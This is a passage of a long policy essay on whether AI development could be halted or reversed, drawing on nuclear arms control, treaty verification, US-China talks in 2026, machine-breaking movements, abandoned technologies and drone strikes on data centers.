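Governments faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and their first attempt to solve it failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities from uranium mining onward, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither government would accept a period in which the other had the advantage. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

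The United States then considered stopping alone. Advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet version, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity, and would have built the weapon anyway. His account is among the most direct historical evidence for the arms race argument. The world's stockpile grew to around 70,000 warheads by 1986.

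Yet the same rivals made agreements that lasted. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections to verify a ban.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty wasn't the only reason, since many countries relied on American or Soviet protection. It also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

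Warhead numbers have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1986, helped by treaties with inspections and by the end of the Cold War. In September 1991, without a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. Going first was relatively safe for Bush because he kept thousands of long-range warheads. A country that was the only one to stop developing AI would have less to protect it.

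Some of this progress has since been reversed. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, ended in February 2026, as El Balad, an Egyptian news site, noted. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable for binding talks. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from the Chinese state-run outlet Global Times, calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

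This history shows that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves. But the nuclear powers limited weapons they already had, and each kept enough to deter the others. A halt before superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up something none of them has built yet. The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without the bomb promised not to build one, but the strongest powers kept theirs.

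### Three plans for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known call for a state-enforced halt in a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought a six-month pause was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different kind of limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks tools without this combination could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the three and relies on a coalition led by the United States and China.

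| Plan | What it would limit | How others would check | What would happen to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | All large training runs, under a compute ceiling that falls as methods improve | Governments track sales of AI chips and use intelligence on unapproved clusters | States use force if necessary, including airstrikes on data centers |
| Aguirre | Training above about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and running a system above about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Companies account for compute, with help from security features in the chips | Courts hold developers strictly liable, and governments enforce the caps |
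| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Inspectors monitor chips and facilities, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | States move from diplomacy and sanctions to stronger measures |

Aguirre's training ceiling is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. It would leave companies much more room to build useful systems, but a dangerous one might also fit under it, especially once methods have improved for a few years. His liability rules are meant to address some of the dangerous systems it misses. The MIRI draft has a larger safety margin but would stop a good deal of work that might have been harmless.

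Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement caused most of the controversy. He wrote that countries should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

If a secret training run could kill everyone, as he assumes, then a war that killed a great many people would be the lesser disaster. A credible threat of war might also deter governments from racing alone, and so never have to be carried out. But the premise has to be nearly certain to justify risking such a war, and governments would have to act on intelligence that could be wrong.

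The threat of force is least credible against nuclear-armed rivals, where it matters most. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop such a rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might take the risk if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. But by then an attack might come too late.

### Secrecy and cheating

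Critics of a treaty often say that a country could train a model in secret. How easily it could do so depends on how many chips it used. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand hidden chips could reach it in a month.

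That would violate the treaty without producing a frontier model. The same thousand chips would take nearly 80 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A government that wanted to reach that total within ten months would need around 100,000 chips, which would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity. A facility that size is hard to hide from satellites, the power company and the people who worked on it.

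If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, five years of progress would reduce the 80 years to about four months. The draft's limits on research are harder to verify than its limits on chips, because a small team working on a good idea leaves little evidence.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run and check whether the results match. This would catch a company that lied about its work, but only if the inspectors knew where the chips were.

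Countries will worry, with some reason, that inspectors are spies. A monitor that sees enough to rule out a forbidden model might also see military work or valuable trade secrets. Repeating the calculations inside a facility both sides trust would help, but they would first have to agree on who builds it and its equipment.

Countries can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous program. Detecting a problem may not be enough either. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002, so other countries knew something was wrong, but nobody stopped it from testing a bomb in 2006.

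A government under the MIRI treaty could likewise throw out the inspectors and restart the data centers, because the draft leaves the chips intact. Verification would warn the other parties, but they would still have to respond, perhaps within months. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

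### Diplomacy in late 2026

Some people in the industry have shown that will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, the only one it could take alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei asked for a slower pace, not a halt. Neither company promised to stay at a slower pace while its competitors went faster, regardless of anything it had paused for its own safety reasons.

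President Trump rejected the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a fair summary of the first game. In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people had to watch it and be careful.

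His administration has still been talking to China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

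*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 that draws on people involved in the talks, says that in the November round the two sides would discuss how to classify risks, settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent's list of subjects, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), includes sharing ways to test advanced models before release. Neither account mentions a limit on training, which all three plans for a halt require.

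Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major operations, a much narrower promise. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which version the leaders meant.

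Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, although China said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If so, the United States has more room to slow down than the six-month gap between models suggests, but he still wants American laboratories to keep their lead.

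The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two militaries have also been talking more. Military officials held two sets of talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

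McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban less than two months later, but their diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have much less earlier work to build on. The treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported it, at least 11 Republicans would have to as well.

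## What past machine-breaking and abandoned technologies show

People have stopped several technologies, so it is wrong to say that nobody ever has. Some people make that claim to argue that trying for an AI treaty, which looks remote, is pointless. The commentator John Aziz makes a weaker claim in a post on the backlash against data centers. He compares opponents of AI to the Luddites and writes that technology is "very hard to stop". He thinks large corporations are too powerful, and that people come to like machines that save them work, as they did with the washing machine. It is more useful to ask which technologies people gave up, for how long, and why they were able to than to ask whether a technology can be stopped at all.

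### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, took a hammer to a stocking frame after his master scolded him. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, dates the first attacks to February 1811, in the hosiery and lace district between Nottingham, Leicester and Derby. Most knitters there rented their frames from their employers. They wanted better pay and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide cloth.

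They had few legal ways to press these demands. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains that Parliament had repealed many of the laws that regulated wages and apprenticeships, and in 1799 had banned trade unions. So the knitters destroyed about 1,000 of the district's 25,000 frames, or 4 percent, in at least 100 attacks. The destroyed frames were worth between £6,000 and £10,000.

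The movement spread to the woolen workers of Yorkshire in January 1812 and the cotton weavers of Lancashire in April. In both places armed crowds attacked factories. Horn puts the damage from these first outbreaks at perhaps £100,000. Smaller waves of attacks followed until early 1817 and destroyed a few hundred more frames.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal in 1808. In early 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 and sent dozens to Australia. When a crowd attacked a steam-powered weaving factory at Middleton in Lancashire, its defenders killed five people and wounded eighteen. By Horn's count, rioters killed two people in the Luddite and Captain Swing movements combined.

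Wages rose in the Nottingham hosiery trade and employers stopped making cut-ups, but neither gain lasted. Yorkshire's woolen workers delayed shearing frames, which trimmed the surface of finished cloth, by a few years at most. They kept the frames out of use in 1812, but the historian E. P. Thompson cites a report that the county had 1,462 machine-driven shears by 1817, up from 100 in 1806, and that about a third of its 3,378 shearmen had no work.

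Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites objected to who controlled the machines, not to the machines themselves, and recommends the same attitude toward AI. This describes the Nottingham knitters well, since they earned their living on the stocking frame, which had been invented more than 200 years earlier. It's less true of the Yorkshire shearmen, because the shearing frame made their skill nearly worthless no matter who owned it.

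### Bargaining by riot

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) calls the Nottingham kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot". Workers without a union or strike fund could hurt an employer by breaking his machines, burning his hay or spoiling his cloth. Breaking the machines also kept anyone else from doing the strikers' jobs. The method often worked. In the 1740s, Northumberland miners burned pit machinery and won a large raise. After weavers in the West of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted.

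These successes are poor evidence that a revolt could end AI. The miners wanted the pit to reopen at a higher wage, so the owner could end the unrest by raising wages and stay in business. People who want an AI company to shut down can't offer it a similar deal, so it has a strong reason to fight them. Bargaining by riot is a better precedent for people who want a share of the profits or a say in how their employer uses AI.

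Hobsbawm distinguishes machine-breaking meant to put pressure on employers from attacks on new labor-saving machines, which he thinks were rarer than commonly believed and often selective. Between 1778 and 1780, crowds in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and smashed the larger ones built for factories. Proposals to restrict only the largest AI training runs follow similar reasoning.

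Workers also tended to act too late. Employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time a slump came, the machines had new operators, and the displaced workers could destroy some equipment but no longer controlled the work. If that is a general pattern, opponents of AI have a better chance before companies reorganize around it than after mass layoffs.

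Plenty of employers disliked the new machines too. A small master might have to buy one to keep up with a bigger competitor, whether or not it paid for itself. No one in Nottinghamshire informed on a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. Hobsbawm concludes that the innovators won because the state backed them.

He thinks machine-breaking could not have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole but did delay particular machines in particular places. After attacks in Wiltshire between 1799 and 1802, the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on woolen cloth, did not return there until after 1815. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have put manufacturers off mechanized spinning for a generation. But Horn points out that the West of England was already losing its woolen trade to Yorkshire, so its workers were keeping machines out of a shrinking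 industry. Inventors could also move, as James Hargreaves did when he set up again in Nottinghamshire after a mob destroyed his first spinning jenny in 1767.

### Captain Swing

The most successful English machine-breakers were farm laborers. They earned up to half their winter income from threshing, which separates grain from its husks. They did it by hand with a flail, but a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to destroy these machines, and the movement spread across the south and east of England under the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

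Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Horn writes that they destroyed thousands, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the courts carried out only a small fraction of them. Horn counts 19 executions, nine of them for machine-breaking, and says more than 200 machine-breakers went to Australia.

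The laborers soon lost the wage increases they had won, but most of southern England had far fewer threshing machines than before for at least a generation. Hobsbawm judged in 1952 that this was probably the most effective machine-breaking of all, a judgment he and George Rudé repeated in their 1969 book *Captain Swing*.

The laborers may have succeeded partly because farmers didn't much want the machines. Early threshers were expensive and unreliable, and hungry laborers would work for very little. One official in Wiltshire reported that farmers the mob had not yet reached were leaving their machines out for it to destroy. Some magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates that machines deserved the same protection as any other property. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the laborers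 and how much to the farmers' reluctance.

Caprettini and Voth asked whether threshing machines had caused the riots, which historians also blame on bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, added the machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched these to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no known machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

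That gap alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, and in Britain wheat grew best on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the laborers' mood. Before threshers spread, the heavy-clay parishes had been about as restless as the others.

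After allowing for other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, one number divided by the other gives the effect of a machine:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

This figure is too high to take literally, because the records left out most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. If the records included roughly one machine in nine everywhere, the real difference between the two kinds of parish was nearer 0.3 machines, and each machine led to about 0.7 riots, which would still be a large effect.

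The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where laborers could leave for other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive. Still, the comparisons suggest that AI would be more likely to provoke a revolt if it destroyed many jobs quickly in places with no other work.

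The article explains why people revolted but doesn't examine whether revolting helped them. According to a 2017 abstract of the same research, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, areas that had rioted saw farmers adopt less new technology and inventors take out fewer patents for decades. The main text of the published article omits this finding, which is therefore weaker support for Hobsbawm and Rudé than it first appears. Caprettini and Voth cite other economists who think the riots also helped bring about the parliamentary reform of 1832.

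### Spinning machines in revolutionary France

French crowds attacked machines during a revolution, while English machine-breakers faced a government that was never in much danger of falling. Horn argues that the French attacks did much more to slow mechanization.

On 14 July 1789, as Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woolen workers forced their way into the manufacturing district outside Rouen, in Normandy, and burned English-style textile machines. Attacks continued until October. By then, crowds had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently bought in England or copied from English designs. Fewer than a third of the people arrested worked in textiles, and the crowds also attacked tax offices and rioted over food.

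In September, a crowd in Troyes, southeast of Paris, murdered the mayor. Placards had accused him of favoring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanized spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Local firms quietly dropped their plans to buy more machines and told the National Assembly that rioters often attacked them. Officials in other towns made similar decisions. A commission in Yvetot, in Normandy, recommended switching from cotton to linen, which needed no new machinery.

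In Horn's view, fear of further attacks delayed mechanization more than the damage itself did. A manufacturer can replace a jenny, but he may not want to if he thinks the crowd will come back and the authorities won't stop it. Most French textile firms put off mechanizing until after Napoleon took power in 1799, when they thought the workforce was under control.

Two other historians, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, thought instead that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France. The 1790s also brought war and economic collapse, which would have discouraged investors even without machine-breaking. Horn's best evidence is that manufacturers and officials at the time gave fear of the workers as their reason for holding back. This is fairly convincing for Troyes and Normandy, but it can't show how much of France's lag behind Britain came from machine-breaking.

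If Horn is right, a revolution could slow AI by frightening investors even if it destroyed little hardware. But the delay in France lasted only about a decade, and Britain used those years to extend its lead. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Saint-Étienne, where a crowd wrecked Jacques Sauvade's new fork-making machines. He moved to the Vosges, in eastern France, and the industry flourished there but died out in Saint-Étienne.

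### Firearms in Japan

Some people who think a society can give up a useful technology cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese had made excellent firearms in the 1500s and then stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin thought it also proved that a society without economic growth could be prosperous and civilized. In *A Giant Step Back*, a mostly friendly review, the historian Watt (1979) could not see how it proved that.

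Japanese historians also reject the main claim, according to Enomoto's (2018) summary of their research in *Giving Up the Gun?*. A 1588 decree ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, but officials mainly wanted to stop them from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Peasants kept guns for hunting and protecting crops. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In villages on one mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

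Alexander Astroth partly defends Perrin. In a passage quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), he says he thinks gun-making and innovation stopped in the 1600s because the Tokugawa government deliberately ended them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. The growing number of guns in the mountain villages makes it doubtful that manufacture stopped completely. But if he is right about innovation, Japan is an example of a halt in which people kept the guns they had and nobody developed better ones.

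Conditions in Japan were unusually favorable. The country was at peace, the government restricted foreign trade, and no outside power seriously threatened it for two centuries. This security ended when American warships arrived in 1853 and the Japanese found themselves far behind in weapons.

### Technologies given up without a revolt

The best counterexamples to the saying are technologies abandoned without any machine-breaking. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collects many of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Most governments that considered or started nuclear weapons programs abandoned them. The United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union canceled an early computer network similar to the internet. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous new weapons more easily than weapons nobody built. They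 also tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked.

Maas's longer list has about 160 candidates, but he says many need much more investigation. Some already look doubtful. He includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but gasoline cars could also travel much farther.

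Maas says that investors avoided sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. That may not be the whole explanation, since Horn records that 500 sawyers took apart a new mechanical sawmill in 1768. But if a false belief did hold back a profitable machine, the belief that nobody can stop AI could also affect what happens to AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar point from two historians, who say that believing technology drives history has real consequences even if the belief is wrong.

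Katja Grace, a co-founder of the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often slow or avoid valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research. She found human genetic enhancement especially striking because hardly anyone pursues it, even though it might make a country more competitive. These cases show that economic value alone doesn't make a technology irresistible. However, a government would wait twenty years for enhanced children to grow up, while an AI company can start selling a new model within weeks.

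The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about half the usual time from the 1970s until 2003. It burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom angered people on the ground. The US Senate cut funding for an American rival in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over American land two years later. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Few travelers would pay so much more to arrive a few hours earlier, so airlines lost little by giving it up. Several companies now want to bring back supersonic passenger flight, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

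**German nuclear power.** Germany had 19 working reactors when it began a phase-out in 2002, and it closed the last of them in 2023. Protest movements had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, but elected governments ended it by law. One government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed its decision within months, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

Meigs (2026), in *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, presents Germany's exit from nuclear power as a warning. He quotes the current energy minister, who called it "a huge mistake", and Meigs blames it for high energy prices and a weak economy. The loss of Russian gas in 2022 better explains much of the price rise, though keeping the reactors would have helped. Even if Meigs is right about the cost, the exit is evidence against inevitability, since a rich country gave up a working technology and accepted the expense.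 A reader commented under his column that destroying something that works is different from stopping something that doesn't exist yet. Germany gave up a technology it already relied on, which is usually harder than stopping one before it is built.

Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning since Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, although no binding worldwide treaty forbids it and the United States has no federal law against it. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few doctors would take that risk with a child. Demand is also small, because most people who can't conceive have other options. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for creating gene-edited babies, which suggests how a state might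 treat someone who cloned one.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, before there was a treaty. More than 180 countries have now joined the 1972 convention against these weapons. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention but kept a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, and hid part of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Defectors described the program after 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

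Ken Alibek, one of those defectors and a former senior manager at Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The ban had no inspectors, and it did not reassure even the Soviet Union, which was breaking it. Yet the Soviet Union could not dominate the United States, which went without biological weapons all those years but had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. This is one of the few cases in which a great power gave up a weapon alone and its main rival carried on, without disastrous results.

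### Where AI fits

The table compares these cases on four conditions that could make a technology easier or harder to give up. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Technology | Commercial demand | Substitutes | Outside rivals | Ease of detection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing frames in Yorkshire | Strong | Hand shearing, at higher cost | Other cloth districts | Easy | Returned within a few years |
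| Threshing machines in southern England | Weak | Cheap hand labor | Few | Easy | Stayed scarce for a generation |
| Spinning machines in France | Strong among large firms | Hand spinning, linen | Britain | Easy | Delayed about a decade |
| Firearms in Japan | Moderate, mostly for farming and hunting | Swords and bows | None until 1853 | Moderate | Stayed in use, but innovation may have stopped |
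| Supersonic airliners | Weak | Slower jets | Briefly the Soviet Union | Very easy | Out of service since 2003 |
| German nuclear power | Strong | Wind, solar, coal, gas, imports | Not a major factor | Very easy | Ended after 21 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Fertility treatment, adoption | Few | Hard | No confirmed case |
| Biological weapons | None | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Military rivals | Hard | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |

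Commercial demand for AI is much stronger than it was for most of these technologies. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while Concorde's airlines and many of the farmers with threshing machines had little to lose by giving them up. Maas noted in 2022 that restraint was easier when a project took years to pay off and had no profitable uses in the meantime. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. He also thought that public aversion helped and was weaker for AI, but that aversion has grown since then, as the opposition to data centers shows.

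Whether AI has good substitutes depends on what people are asked to give up. In a reversal, an office that relied on a model would have to go back to human workers and older software. That might suit the workers, as hand threshing did, but it would cost the employer money. A halt is more like the end of Concorde, after which people still flew to New York, but on slower planes.

Rivalry between countries is the main reason AI would be harder to abandon than these earlier technologies. Germany could close its reactors without much concern about who kept theirs, and Japan had no serious rival for two centuries, but American and Chinese leaders worry about each other constantly. The French spinning machines are probably the nearest parallel, because Britain pulled ahead while French firms waited. The American decision to give up biological weapons suggests that a country can sometimes safely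 stop first, but AI has far more uses in war and business than those weapons do.

Violations of a halt are easier to detect than violations of a reversal. A frontier data center is much closer to a reactor than to a secret laboratory in how easily it can be found, but a copy of an open-weight model on someone's computer is harder to find than anything in the table.

No technology in the table combined strong demand, poor substitutes and a powerful rival, so none is a direct precedent for ending AI altogether. A halt that the United States and China both accepted would be easier than ending AI, because people would keep today's models and neither country would have to stop alone. But it would still have to overcome stronger commercial demand than any of these bans did.

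## Whether AI systems could be physically destroyed

The machine-breakers of 1811 and 1830 could wreck a machine with hand tools, and some owners never bought another. AI companies have far more equipment than those owners did, keep it in many buildings and can usually afford to replace it. Whether anyone could destroy enough of it to matter depends mostly on who tries, because a small group, a hostile state and a coalition of governments would face very different problems.

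### A small group

A small group could at most hope to put a few buildings out of service, and accidents show roughly what effect that has. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public online services. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, because the system storing them had no outside backup. Officials needed weeks to restore most of the services. This was a serious nuisance for South Koreans, but the country didn't lose the ability to build or run anything.

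AI companies are harder to hurt this way. They run their models in many data centers and can send customers' requests elsewhere when one fails. They also keep more than one copy of the weights and can resume an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint. Losing a large site might delay a company's next model by weeks or months, but it would not set back its competitors.

### Data centers in the wars of 2026

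States have much better weapons, and in 2026 Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Chris Stokel-Walker for *Scientific American* that 2026 was the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centers became commonplace. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) carried Stokel-Walker's article in Ukrainian.

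Iran began attacking data centers in early March, in retaliation for an American and Israeli bombing campaign. Its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain damaged it, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). RUSI, a British defense think tank, considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE data centers (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). By August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, according to Egypt Independent (2026).

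AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most did so before further damage in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September, after six months of trying, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and would next report on Bahrain in early 2027, when the region will have been down for at least eight months.

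Russia began striking commercial data centers in Ukraine systematically in September. After the first attack, the cloud companies that rented space there moved most of their services to reserve sites, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026). Later strikes did more harm. About 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble getting online, several television channels stopped broadcasting, and one operator, Cosmonova, said its ruined data center would never reopen. One of the strikes killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

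Preparation made a large difference. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that another Kyiv operator, Datagroup, told customers all its services were still running from backup sites after a strike damaged its data center. The web-hosting company MiroHost lost the building that housed its servers, but it had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so only about one customer in 20 noticed.

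Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which provides search, maps, email, taxis, payments and cloud computing across Russia. Between 8 and 11 October drones struck three of its data centers. Two stopped completely and the third lost several modules, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков*. People couldn't open their stored photographs or pay in shops with Yandex Pay. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) also reports problems at government agencies, and at supermarkets and online marketplaces that rented Yandex's computers.

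Yandex's search, maps, taxi and email services were partly working again by 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Taxi drivers took orders by phone and got addresses by text message. Yandex restored key parts of its cloud on 23 October and declared the disruption over as of 19 November, six weeks after the first strike. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which they said normally takes months (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026)).

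Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It told reporters that the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which want to reassure their customers. The permanent losses are easier to believe because neither Yandex nor AWS wanted to announce them.

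Two later strikes on Russian data centers had little visible effect. The social media company VK said its services ran normally after a drone hit one of its sites. An executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said much the same, but Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports that the bank's data center was still under construction.

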